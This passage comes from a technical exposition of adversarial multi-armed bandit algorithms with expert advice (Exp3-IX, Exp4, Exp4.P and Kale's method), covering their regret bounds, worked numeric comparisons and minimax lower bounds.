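The best action's estimated total therefore cannot be much too low, and by the usual argument with the total weight, the learner earns nearly as much as the largest estimated total. But averaged over the learner's probabilities, the bonus adds $K\beta$ per round, or $\beta KT$ in all, that the learner does not earn. The two terms in β are equal at $\beta=\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(KT)}$. In the example each is about 2,630.

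The 2002 proof lets the multiplier in the exponent shrink over time, which allows the mean of the process to grow to T, so T appears inside the logarithm. With $\beta=2\sqrt{\ln(KT/\delta)/(KT)}$, Auer and colleagues prove that the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$4\sqrt{KT\ln\frac{KT}\delta}+4\sqrt{\tfrac53KT\ln K}+8\ln\frac{KT}\delta.$$

A learner that does not know $T$ can use the doubling trick, with smaller failure probabilities for later blocks so that they add up to at most $\delta$. Auer and colleagues deduce that, for any function $f$ that grows without bound, the regret divided by $\sqrt{T\ln T\,f(T)}$ has a limit superior of at most zero with probability one. The learner is therefore Hannan consistent under bandit feedback.

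Exp3.P still has to draw uniformly in a fixed share of rounds, no matter how clear the best action has become. In the example, the 2002 tuning gives γ ≈ 0.0235, or about 2,350 uniform draws in 100,000 rounds.

### Exp3-IX: a slightly larger denominator

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that these draws are unnecessary. Exp3-IX is the loss version of Exp3 with the estimate

$$\bar\ell_t(i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)+\gamma} & \text{if } I_t=i,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

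Here γ appears only in the denominator, and the learner draws from the exponential weights alone. IX stands for "implicit exploration". *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (Kocák, Neu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the estimate and used it in games where one draw also reveals the losses of related actions. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes uniform draws and implicit exploration as two ways of accepting bias to reduce variance, since uniform draws bias the learner's probabilities and implicit exploration biases the estimates.

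The mean of $\bar\ell_t(i)$ is the true loss times $p/(p+\gamma)$. For K = 10 and T = 100,000, Neu's tuning gives η = 0.00215 and γ = η/2 = 0.00107. The estimated loss is then on average about 1% too low for an action with probability 0.1, and about half the true loss for one with probability 0.001. The learner therefore moves away from actions with high estimated losses more slowly. The estimate also stays below 1/γ, so with η = 2γ a single draw cannot reduce a weight to less than $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, of its previous value. In the example with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the extra draw of action 2 adds about 69 to its estimated total instead of 5,800.

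Because the bias makes losses look smaller, the remaining danger is that chance makes the best action look too bad, and a supermartingale argument rules this out. The inequality $z/(1+z/2)\le\ln(1+z)$ gives

$$e^{2\gamma\bar\ell_t(i)}\ \le\ 1+2\gamma\,\tilde\ell_t(i),$$

where $\tilde\ell_t(i)$ is the ordinary importance-weighted estimate. The right-hand side has mean $1+2\gamma\ell_t(i)$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell_t(i)}$. The exponential of 2γ times the accumulated overestimate therefore has mean at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the estimated totals $\bar L_T(i)$ and the true totals $L_T(i)$ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ′ and for all actions at once,

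$$\bar L_T(i)-L_T(i)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(K/\delta')}{2\gamma}.$$

No lower limit on $p_t(i)$ appears anywhere in this step.

The rest follows Exp3's proof. The learner's average estimate is $\sum_ip_t(i)\bar\ell_t(i)=\ell_t(I_t)-\gamma\sum_i\bar\ell_t(i)$, and the second-moment term $\sum_ip_t(i)\bar\ell_t(i)^2$ is at most $\sum_i\bar\ell_t(i)$. If $k$ is the action that turns out best, then

$$R_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}\eta+\big(\bar L_T(k)-L_T(k)\big)+\Big(\frac\eta2+\gamma\Big)\sum_i\bar L_T(i).$$

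The inequality for the estimated totals bounds the middle term. The same argument, applied to all actions together, shows that the last sum exceeds the true one, which is at most KT, by no more than $\ln(1/\delta')/(2\gamma)$ with probability at least 1 − δ′. It loses no factor of K, because only one estimate per round differs from zero. With $\eta=2\gamma=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ and δ′ = δ/2, Neu's theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

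$$R_T\ \le\ 2\sqrt{2KT\ln K}+\Big(\sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\ln K}}+1\Big)\ln\frac2\delta.$$

The algorithm does not use δ, so the bound holds at every confidence level. When the horizon $T$ is unknown, the rates $\eta_t=2\gamma_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$ give a bound of the same form, with first term $4\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the bounds for ten actions, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01.

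| Algorithm and source of the bound | What the bound limits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 (loss version) | Average over runs | 2,146 |
| Exp3.P, Auer and colleagues | 99% of runs | 25,151 |
| Exp3.P with later constants, $5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ | 99% of runs | 13,536 |
| Exp3-IX, Neu | 99% of runs | 9,235 |
| Exp3-IX, Lattimore and Szepesvári | 99% of runs | 6,490 |

Part of the spread comes from rounding in the proofs. The last line of Neu's proof supports half the stated coefficient of $\sqrt{2KT/\ln K}\,\ln(2/\delta)$, which would lower the Exp3-IX value to about 6,770. The constant 5.15 in the Exp3.P bound comes from merging several terms, and adding them separately gives about 9,890. Exp3-IX still has the better guarantee, at roughly three times Exp3's bound on the average regret. For plain Exp3, the two-action example rules out any useful guarantee at this confidence level in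 long games, because its bad event has probability about 1.5%.

A learner that fixes δ in advance can get a smaller regret bound at that level. Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound for Exp3-IX is 6,139 when tuned to δ = 0.01. At δ = 0.000001, the tuned bound is about 8,640 and the untuned bound is about 10,700. The untuned bound grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ and the tuned one with its square root. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this trade-off as unavoidable. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most $B\sqrt{KT}$ on every table, then for small δ some table makes its regret at least of order $\frac1B\sqrt{KT}\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability δ.

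### Simulations

Neu tested Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on ten actions over a million rounds. Each loss was drawn independently and was either 0 or 1. Actions 1 to 8 had a mean loss of 0.5, and action 9 had a mean loss of 0.4. Action 10 had a mean loss of 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. Action 10's total loss falls below action 9's only after about 833,000 rounds, but a learner that notices the change at once can finish with a much lower total loss than either action. A learner that always plays action 9 has a final regret of about 50,000.

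Neu ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many learning rates, from a hundredth to a hundred times the theoretical value, and recorded the regret halfway through and at the end. Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P, and was much more robust than Exp3 once the losses had changed. The test covers a single design, which penalises algorithms for abandoning an action too early. In several of his experiments, the algorithms with implicit exploration still drew every action roughly $\sqrt T$ times, so Neu leaves open whether near-optimal guarantees require that much exploration.

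Lattimore and Szepesvári ran Exp3 and Exp3-IX on their two-action example for several values of α between 0.28 and 0.30. They did 500 runs of 10,000 rounds for each value. Exp3's regret was negative in some runs and above 3,000 in others, while Exp3-IX's regret stayed between roughly −800 and −400.

### From pseudo-regret to expected regret

Auer and Chiang (2016) explain in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that a bound on pseudo-regret also limits the expected regret against an oblivious adversary if the bound holds for every loss table. A bound that holds only for random losses does not carry over to expected regret, as the earlier game of fair coins shows.

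The implication fails against an adaptive adversary. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Dani and Hayes, 2006) constructs adaptive payoffs for which the algorithm of Auer and colleagues has an expected regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$. The algorithm's expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$ when the payoffs do not depend on its past choices.

High-probability bounds avoid this difficulty. Their supermartingale arguments condition on the past in every round, so the losses may depend on earlier draws. The arguments also cover all K actions at once, including the one that turns out best. For this reason, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses Exp3-IX against an adaptive adversary to train text generators that may decline to answer.

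A high-probability bound also limits the expected regret. If one algorithm satisfies $R_T\le a+b\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at least 1 − δ for every δ, then integrating over δ gives $\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le a+b$. For Exp3-IX with ten actions and 100,000 rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári's constants give an upper bound of about 4,840 on the expected regret against any adversary, oblivious or adaptive.

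## Exp4: competing with the best strategy in a pool

The bandit bounds so far compare the learner with the best single action, which is a weak standard in many problems. McMahan and Streeter (2009), in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, give the example of a search engine that chooses an advertisement for each query. Any one advertisement would do terribly if shown for every query, so low regret against the best advertisement means little. A more useful comparator is the best of several rules for matching advertisements to queries, where each rule is an expert whose advice changes with the query.

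Exp4 extends Exp3 to such a pool. With $\xi^n_t(i)$ again the probability that expert $n$ gives action $i$ in round $t$, the expert's loss is

$$y_t(n)=\sum_i\xi^n_t(i)\,\ell_t(i).$$

After each round the learner sees only the loss of the action it drew. The advice may depend on anything the expert knows, such as the query or the time of day. (An expert that learns from the learner's own draws raises a further difficulty, because its advice would have been different if the learner had always followed it.)

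### Treating each expert as an action

A learner can run Exp3 with the experts in place of the actions. In each round it draws an expert, follows its advice and divides the observed loss by the probability of having drawn that expert. Exp3's proof applies with the number of experts $N$ in place of the number of actions $K$, and bounds the regret over $T$ rounds by $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. For 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds, this is about 37,200. With more than about 5,800 experts, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing about the regret.

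The weakness of this approach is that the learner finds out about only one expert per round. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues, 2010) describes a pool in which this makes the learner likely to fail. Suppose action 1 always loses 0 and action 2 always loses 1. One expert recommends action 1, and 200,000 others recommend action 2. A learner that follows a randomly chosen expert in each of 100,000 rounds has only a 39% chance of trying the good one, and if it doesn't, it loses 1 in every round. But playing action 2 once reveals the loss of all 200,000 experts that recommended it.

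### The algorithm

Exp4 uses each observed loss to update the estimated total loss of every expert that gave the drawn action a positive probability. The fourth "exp" in its name stands for "expert". In the version for losses, the learner chooses a learning rate η and starts with an estimated total loss $\tilde L(n)=0$ for every expert $n$. In each round $t$ it does the following.

1. Read the advice $\xi^n_t$ of every expert.
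2. Compute each expert's share, $q_t(n)=e^{-\eta\tilde L(n)}\big/\sum_m e^{-\eta\tilde L(m)}$.
3. Average the advice with these shares, $p_t(i)=\sum_n q_t(n)\,\xi^n_t(i)$.
4. Draw an action $I_t$ from $p_t$, and suffer and observe the loss $\ell_t(I_t)$.
5. Compute the importance-weighted estimate $\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$ for the drawn action.
6. For every expert, add $\tilde y_t(n)=\xi^n_t(I_t)\,\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$ to $\tilde L(n)$.

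Suppose experts A, B and C have shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B recommend action 1, and C recommends action 2. Exp4 then draws action 1 with probability 0.8. If it draws action 1 and sees a loss of 0.4, it adds 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to the totals of both A and B. A learner that treated experts as actions would draw an expert instead, and if it drew B and saw the same loss, it would add 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 to B's total and nothing to A's. The estimate for B has the correct mean of 0.4 under both methods, but its mean square is 0.2 under Exp4 and 0.53 under the other method.

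If there are K experts and each always recommends a different action, Exp4 is the same algorithm as Exp3.

### The proof

The proof is Exp3's with one new step. Following the total weight of the N experts instead of the K actions gives, for every expert $m$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_nq_t(n)\tilde y_t(n)-\tilde L_T(m)\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}\eta+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_nq_t(n)\tilde y_t(n)^2.$$

In the first sum over experts, the products of shares and advice add up to $p_t(I_t)$, by the definition of $p_t$. This cancels the denominator and leaves the learner's actual loss $\ell_t(I_t)$.

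The new step concerns the sum of squares. A probability is at most 1, so $\xi^n_t(I_t)^2\le\xi^n_t(I_t)$, and

$$\sum_nq_t(n)\,\frac{\xi^n_t(I_t)^2\,\ell_t(I_t)^2}{p_t(I_t)^2}\ \le\ \frac{\ell_t(I_t)^2}{p_t(I_t)^2}\sum_nq_t(n)\,\xi^n_t(I_t)=\frac{\ell_t(I_t)^2}{p_t(I_t)}.$$

The average of the right-hand side over the draw is $\sum_i\ell_t(i)^2$, which is at most K regardless of the number of experts. When the learner treats experts as actions, the corresponding average is a sum over experts and can be as large as N.

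The estimates have the right means, so taking expectations gives a pseudo-regret of at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta TK/2$. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(TK)}$ this is

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln N},$$

the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove. N remains only inside the logarithm.

For the pool of 200,001 experts, the bound is about 2,210. Each draw of action 2 lowers the weights of all 200,000 bad experts together, and the learner settles on action 1 after about 1,100 losses.

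The table gives the bounds for ten actions, 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds. The constant is 2.63 in Auer and colleagues' bound and $\sqrt2$ in the loss version.

| | Bound with the 2002 constant | Bound in the loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 with experts as actions | about 69,000 | 37,200 |
| Exp4 | about 6,900 | 3,720 |
| Every loss revealed | | 588 |

Exp4's bound is smaller than Exp3's by a factor of $\sqrt{N/K}$, which is 10 here. The loss version's bound is $2\sqrt K$ times the full-information bound, as in the game without experts. Increasing the pool to a million experts raises the loss version's bound from 3,720 to about 5,260.

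### The uniform expert

Auer and colleagues presented Exp4 for rewards. As in their Exp3, the learner draws uniformly at random with probability γ, and the learning rate is γ/K. They also assumed that the pool contains the uniform expert, which gives every action probability 1/K in every round. If $G$ is the total reward of the best expert, their bound on the regret is

$$(e-1)\gamma G+\frac{K\ln N}\gamma.$$

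Only one step of the proof uses the assumption that the pool contains the uniform expert. The error term in the proof contains the average of the K actions' total rewards, which is exactly what the uniform expert earns. If that expert is in the pool, the average is at most $G$. Without the assumption, the average is still at most T, so the bound holds for any pool with T in place of $G$. A learner that tunes γ to the horizon therefore doesn't need the uniform expert, which matters only for a bound that shrinks when even the best expert earns little.

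Satisfying the assumption also has little effect on the guarantee, since adding one expert to 1,000 raises the bound of 6,900 by less than 1. Auer and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, namely that some fixed weighted average of the experts' advice is uniform in every round. A pool meets this condition if, for example, it includes K experts that each always recommend a different action.

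The loss version needs no such condition, because its error term is at most K per round whatever the pool contains.

### When the experts resemble one another

The step that removed N from the bound is wasteful when no expert gives an action a high probability. Let $s_t(i)$ be the highest probability that any expert gives action $i$ in round $t$. Replacing $\xi^n_t(I_t)^2$ by $s_t(I_t)\,\xi^n_t(I_t)$ instead of by $\xi^n_t(I_t)$ makes the average of the second-moment sum at most

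$$S_t=\sum_i\max_n\xi^n_t(i).$$

McMahan and Streeter introduced this quantity, which is 1 if all experts give the same advice and never exceeds K or N. If each expert recommends a single action, it is the number of different actions recommended. With a suitable learning rate, the regret is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N\sum_tS_t}$. If the 1,000 experts in the example never recommend more than two different actions in a round, the bound falls from 3,720 to about 1,660.

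Their own algorithm, NEXP, solves a linear program in each round to decide how to explore, and its bound depends on the largest $S_t$ over all rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári later showed that plain Exp4 achieves the bound with the sum of the $S_t$ instead. Since $S_t$ is at most N, the guarantee for plain Exp4 is also at least as good as that of Exp3 with experts as actions, even when there are more actions than experts.

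McMahan and Streeter compute regret bounds for an advertising problem with 10,000 advertisements, 1,000 experts, 100,000 rounds and $S_t$ of at most 20. The bound per round is 0.097 for NEXP, 0.689 for Exp3 with experts as actions, and 2.178 for the 2002 version of Exp4. The last bound is useless because no learner can lose more than 1 per round. In their experiments on advertising data, Exp4 did significantly worse than Exp3. In a share of rounds, the 2002 version draws uniformly from all the actions, and with 10,000 advertisements nearly all of these draws go to ones that no expert recommends.

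Other applications have very few experts. Baram and colleagues used Exp4 to choose among three algorithms that each pick the next example for a person to label, from collections of 215 to 8,300 examples. In this setting $S_t$ is at most 3, while K is in the hundreds or thousands.

The measure $S_t$ has a flaw, which is that it never falls below 1. If two experts give almost the same advice, the regret against the better one should be tiny, yet the bound is still at least $\sqrt{2T\ln 2}$. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, removed this floor for experts whose advice is the same in every round and known in advance. Let $r(i)$ be the lowest probability that any expert gives action $i$. All the estimates $\tilde y_t(n)$ contain the common part $r(I_t)\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$. Subtracting it from all of them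 does not change the shares, so the proof can use the smaller numbers that remain. The regret is then at most $\sqrt{2TS^*\ln N}$, where

$$S^*=\sum_i\Big(\max_n\xi^n(i)-\min_n\xi^n(i)\Big).$$

For two experts, $S^*$ is twice the total variation distance between their advice, so it shrinks to zero as their advice becomes alike. But it gives no improvement over $S$ if every action has at least one expert that gives it zero probability. Suppose there are 101 actions and 101 experts, and each expert avoids a different action and spreads its probability evenly over the other 100. Their advice is almost identical, but $S^*$ equals $S$, which is 1.01.

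Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, found a measure without this defect by subtracting a different common part, the observed loss $\ell_t(I_t)$ itself. What remains of expert $n$'s estimate is

$$\ell_t(I_t)\,\frac{\xi^n_t(I_t)-p_t(I_t)}{p_t(I_t)},$$

which is near zero if the expert's advice is close to the learner's own distribution. The mean square over the draw is at most $\sum_i(\xi^n_t(i)-p_t(i))^2/p_t(i)$. This is the chi-squared divergence of the expert's advice from $p_t$. Averaging over the experts with the worst possible shares τ gives the capacity of the pool,

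$$C=\sup_\tau\sum_n\tau(n)\sum_i\frac{\big(\xi^n(i)-\psi(i)\big)^2}{\psi(i)},\qquad \psi(i)=\sum_m\tau(m)\,\xi^m(i).$$

The term comes from information theory. If someone picks an expert at random and draws an action from its advice, the capacity measures how much the action can reveal about which expert it was. It is zero when all the experts agree and never exceeds $S-1$. The remaining estimates can now be negative, though never below −1, and for η up to 1 this only replaces the factor 1/2 in the error term by $e/2$. The resulting bound, for a decreasing learning rate and therefore without knowledge of T, is

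$$2\max\big\{\sqrt{e\,CT\ln N},\ \ln N\big\}.$$

We can compare the measures using an example with ten actions and ten experts. Each expert favours a different action, giving it probability 0.19 and every other action 0.09. The bounds over 100,000 rounds are as follows.

| Measure of the pool | Value | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, K | 10 | 2,146 |
| Sum of highest probabilities, $S$ | 1.9 | 935 |
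| Sum of ranges, $S^*$ | 1 | 679 |
| Capacity, $C$ | 0.09 | 475 |
| Width, $D^*$ | 0.037 | 271 |

The last row is for another algorithm in the 2023 paper, which keeps a distribution over actions instead of weights for the experts. After each round it moves to the mixture of the experts' advice that best balances the latest estimated losses against the distance from its current distribution. The width $D^*$ is the smallest number for which some distribution is within Kullback–Leibler divergence $D^*$ of every expert's advice. The regret is at most $\sqrt{2TKD^*}$, and $D^*$ is at most $\ln N$. This algorithm does better than Exp4 in the table, but in other pools its bound is worse than the one based on $S^*$.

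The capacity bound extends to advice that changes from round to round, with $\sum_tC_t$ in place of $CT$ and some smaller terms. The learner can set the learning rate without computing the capacities, using only an upper bound on them such as the largest $S_t-1$ so far. If the losses are random and one expert is better than the rest by a gap $g$, Eldowa and colleagues prove that Exp4 with another learning-rate schedule has regret of order $C\ln T\ln(NT)/g$, and still of order $\sqrt{CT\ln T\ln N}$ on adversarial losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues have since improved the dependence on agreement by a logarithmic factor.

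All these gains depend on the learner seeing which action it drew. Eldowa and colleagues also consider a learner that picks an expert and sees only that expert's average loss $y_t(n)$. For a certain family of pools, they prove that this learner's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{NT}$, even as the capacity approaches zero. With only the average, the learner cannot tell which other experts would have incurred the same loss.

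### The cost of N weights

As under full information, computing time limits the size of the pool. In each round Exp4 reads N distributions, averages them and updates N weights, which takes time proportional to NK. This is trivial for 1,000 experts and ten actions, but natural pools can be much larger. A website that sorts its users into five groups and has 21 articles to offer can assign an article to each group in $21^5$, or about 4.1 million, ways. If each assignment is an expert, $\ln N$ is only 15.2, but plain Exp4 would do about 86 million multiplications per visit.

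Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this particular pool needs only 105 stored numbers. Suppose a visitor belongs to group $b$ to the degree $d_t(b)$, and these degrees add up to 1. The expert that assigns article $a_b$ to group $b$ recommends that article with probability $d_t(b)$, adding the probabilities if several groups share an article. Its estimated loss is therefore a sum with one term per group, and its weight is a product with one factor per group:

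$$e^{-\eta\tilde L(a)}=\prod_bg_b(a_b),\qquad g_b(j)=\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_sd_s(b)\,\tilde\ell_s(j)\Big).$$

The sum of these products over all 4.1 million experts equals the product over the five groups of $\sum_jg_b(j)$. The probability of drawing article $j$ then simplifies to

$$p_t(j)=\sum_bd_t(b)\,\frac{g_b(j)}{\sum_{j'}g_b(j')}.$$

The learner in effect runs five forecasters, one per group, which share every observation. The time per round grows with the number of groups times the number of articles. This method works because the advice splits into a sum over groups, and an arbitrary pool need not have this structure. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the set of all prunings of a decision tree might also allow a fast method.

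Some pools are infinite, such as all the rules that choose between two actions by comparing a number with a threshold. Here $\ln N$ is infinite too, and no learner can keep its regret small against an adversary. In each round the adversary shows the midpoint of an interval and tosses a coin to decide which action loses 1. It then uses the half of the interval whose thresholds would have chosen correctly as the interval for the next round. Over $T$ rounds every learner loses $T/2$ on average, while some threshold chooses correctly every time.

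If the situations and losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can reduce the infinite pool to a finite one. Beygelzimer and colleagues do this for two actions and pools of finite VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of situations on which the experts can produce every possible pattern of choices. For thresholds of this kind, $d$ is 1. The learner first draws actions uniformly and groups experts that gave the same advice throughout this phase. It then runs a version of Exp4 on one expert from each group. With $d=1$, $T=100{,}000$ and a failure probability of 1%, the first phase lasts about 1,740 rounds and leaves at most about 4,700 experts. The regret is of order $\sqrt{Td\ln T}$ with high probability. An earlier approach, which explores first and then commits to the expert that looks best, has regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

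### Guarantees for a single run

Exp3 is a special case of Exp4, so the two-action example in which Exp3 sometimes has linear regret also applies to Exp4. To avoid this, Beygelzimer and colleagues extended the bonus of Exp3.P to experts in an algorithm called Exp4.P. It works with rewards, keeps every action's probability at or above $\sqrt{\ln N/(KT)}$, and gives expert $n$ a bonus proportional to $\sum_i\xi^n_t(i)/p_t(i)$, which is large for an expert that recommends rarely drawn actions. If the pool contains the uniform expert and $\ln(N/\delta)\le KT$, the regret is at most $6\sqrt{KT\ln(N/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Neu replaced both the bonus and the minimum probability with implicit exploration. His Exp4-IX is the loss version of Exp4 with $p_t(I_t)+\gamma$ in the denominator of the estimate, and it needs neither uniform draws nor a uniform expert. Its high-probability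 bound is the Exp3-IX bound with $\ln N$ in place of $\ln K$.

For ten actions, 1,000 experts, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the regret bound is about 20,400 for Exp4.P and 10,300 for Exp4-IX. Exp4's pseudo-regret bound is 3,720.

### A test on news recommendation

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested Exp4.P on the front page of Yahoo!, which highlights one article from a small set for each visitor. A click earns a reward of 1. For a fraction of visits between 1 and 9 May 2009, the site had chosen the article uniformly at random. The resulting log covers over 41 million visits and 253 articles, with about 21 on offer at any time. Because the choices were random, the log gives an unbiased estimate of the click rate any other algorithm would have achieved. The experts were the assignments of articles to five user groups described above. The implementation used the product formula and raised only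 the probabilities that were too low, instead of mixing in uniform draws for every article.

The comparison included Exp4, with γ set to minimise its 2002 bound, and an ε-greedy method, which usually follows the best-looking expert and occasionally draws at random. The visits were split into a learning part and a deployment part. In the learning part, each algorithm chose articles and saw the clicks. In the deployment part, the site would show the article that the algorithm currently estimated to be best, and the algorithm would not learn from the response. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice.

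| | Exp4.P | Exp4 | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| While learning | 1.0525 | 1.0988 | 1.3827 |
| In deployment | 1.6512 | 1.5309 | 1.4290 |

The order of the three algorithms reverses between the rows. Exp4.P explored the most, so it did little better than random choice while learning, but it found the best assignment, which got 8% more clicks in deployment than Exp4's. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider deployment the more important measure, because a website usually sends far more visitors to the deployment part than to the learning part.

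Regret, however, includes what the learner loses while it learns, and Exp4.P did worst by that measure. The experiment also gives only one figure per algorithm for each part, so it does not test Exp4.P's theoretical advantage over Exp4, which is that very bad runs are rarer.

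## The minimax regret with a pool of strategies

For some numbers of experts N, Exp4's regret bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$ is not of the best possible order. If there are K experts and each always recommends a different action, the game is an ordinary bandit, whose minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With many more experts than actions, a logarithm is unavoidable, because even a learner that sees every loss has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. When N is at least 2K, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$. An algorithm from 2013 attains this order, and a proof from November 2025 shows that no learner can do better.

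### A penalty that depends on N/K

Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, kept Exp4's loss estimates and changed the rule that turns them into shares. His rule is essentially follow-the-regularised-leader with a Tsallis penalty, the device that removes the logarithm from Exp3's bound, now applied to the N experts. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write the penalty as

$$\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big(1-\sum_n q(n)^\alpha\Big)$$

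with a power α between 1/2 and 1. As α approaches 1, the algorithm becomes Exp4. For any smaller α, the pseudo-regret is at most

$$\frac{N^{1-\alpha}-1}{(1-\alpha)\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\sum_n q_t(n)^{2-\alpha}\,\tilde y_t(n)^2.$$

To bound the last sum, suppose that every expert recommends a single action. This loses no generality, because an expert that draws one action from its distribution has the same loss on average. When the learner draws $I_t$, the experts who recommended it all get the estimate $\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$, and the others get 0. The sum over experts is therefore at most

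$$\frac1{p_t(I_t)^2}\sum_{n\text{ recommends }I_t}q_t(n)^{2-\alpha}\ \le\ \frac{p_t(I_t)^{2-\alpha}}{p_t(I_t)^2}=p_t(I_t)^{-\alpha}.$$

The inequality holds because the exponent 2 − α is at least 1, so the sum of the powers is at most the power of the sum, and the shares of these experts add up to $p_t(I_t)$. Averaging over the draw gives $\sum_ip_t(i)^{1-\alpha}$, which is largest when all K actions are equally likely and then equals $K^\alpha$. Tuning η gives a regret of at most

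$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(N^{1-\alpha}-1)\,K^\alpha\,T}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2KT}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(\frac NK\Big)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The number of experts now matters only through N/K. If N = K, the choice α = 1/2 gives $2\sqrt{2KT}$, as for an ordinary bandit. If N/K is large, setting 1 − α to $1/\ln(N/K)$ makes the power of N/K equal to $e$, and the factor 1/(1 − α) supplies $\ln(N/K)$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a formula for α that covers both cases, with the bound

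$$2\sqrt{eKT\,\big(2+\ln(N/K)\big)}.$$

The tuned bound improves on Exp4's only when the pool is not much larger than the set of actions. Once N is at least $K^2$, $\ln(N/K)$ is at least half of $\ln N$, so the two rates differ by a factor of at most √2. The constants narrow the range further, because even with the −1 kept and the best α, the tuned bound is smaller than Exp4's $\sqrt{2TK\ln N}$ only when K exceeds $e\sqrt N$. For 1,000 experts, that means at least 86 actions. With ten actions, 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds, Exp4's bound is 3,720, while the formula above gives about 8,470. With 1,000 actions and 2,000 experts, the Tsallis penalty gives a bound about 17% lower than Exp4's.

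Kale obtained the rate as a by-product. He was solving an open problem that Seldin, Crammer and Bartlett had posed in 2013, about a learner who can read the advice of only M of the N experts in each round. His learner splits the experts into N/M groups of M. It draws a group with probability equal to the group's combined share, draws an action from that group's averaged advice, and updates the estimates of that group alone. With $K'$ the smaller of K and M, the regret is at most

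$$4\sqrt{\frac{K'N}{M}\,T\,\ln\frac{8M}{K'}}.$$

In the example with ten actions and 1,000 experts, reading only 100 experts per round raises this bound from about 10,300 to about 26,500.

### A weaker lower bound and a conjecture

For a long time the best lower bounds came from two simpler games, $\sqrt{KT}$ from the ordinary bandit and $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ from full information. Neither bound contains the product of $K$ and a logarithm.

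Yevgeny Seldin and Gábor Lugosi obtained such a product in 2016. Their adversary plays $m=\ln N/\ln K$ separate bandit games, each with its own hidden good action. There are $K^m=N$ ways to pick one action for each game, and the pool has one expert for every way. Some expert therefore recommends the good action throughout, while the learner has to find it afresh in each game. If every game lasts T/m rounds, it forces regret of order $\sqrt{KT/m}$, and the m games together force

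$$m\sqrt{\frac{KT}m}=\sqrt{KT\,\frac{\ln N}{\ln K}}.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 experts, there are three games. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states the bound for all K, N and T, capped at order T. The bound holds for advice and losses that the adversary fixes in advance.

The table compares the three rates over 100,000 rounds, leaving out all constants.

| Rate | 10 actions, 1,000 experts | 1,000 actions, 1,000,000 experts |
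|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ (Exp4) | 2,628 | 37,169 |
| $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ (Kale) | 2,146 | 26,283 |
| $\sqrt{KT\ln N/\ln K}$ (Seldin and Lugosi's lower bound) | 1,732 | 14,142 |

Kale's rate is at most $\sqrt{\ln K}$ times the lower bound. Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their lower bound was tight, which would have meant that a better algorithm than Kale's existed.

### Learners that choose an expert before seeing the advice

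Two groups then proved that Kale's rate is the best possible for a restricted class of learners. Ito (2024), in *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits*, considered learners that must pick an expert before seeing the round's advice and then play the action that expert recommends. Such learners are called proper. Exp4 and Kale's algorithm both meet this restriction, because drawing an expert with probability equal to its share and then following it gives the same action probabilities as averaging the advice first. Any algorithm that beat Kale's rate would have to use the round's advice in some other way before choosing.

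Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues restrict the learner slightly more. After the round, it sees the advice only of the experts who gave the drawn action a positive probability. Their construction splits the actions into pairs and assigns each pair a group of experts, who recommend only the actions in that pair. One action of each pair always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, so an expert's advice determines its loss. The learner picks an expert without seeing its advice, then learns the losses of every expert in that group, as in the earlier advertising example. Chen, He and Zhang had already proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ for this game.

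This construction fails against an unrestricted learner, which can ignore the experts and play an action whose loss is always 0. Ito's construction is more robust, because a fresh coin flip in each round determines which action of a pair loses, and no action is good in itself.

### The lower bound for every learner

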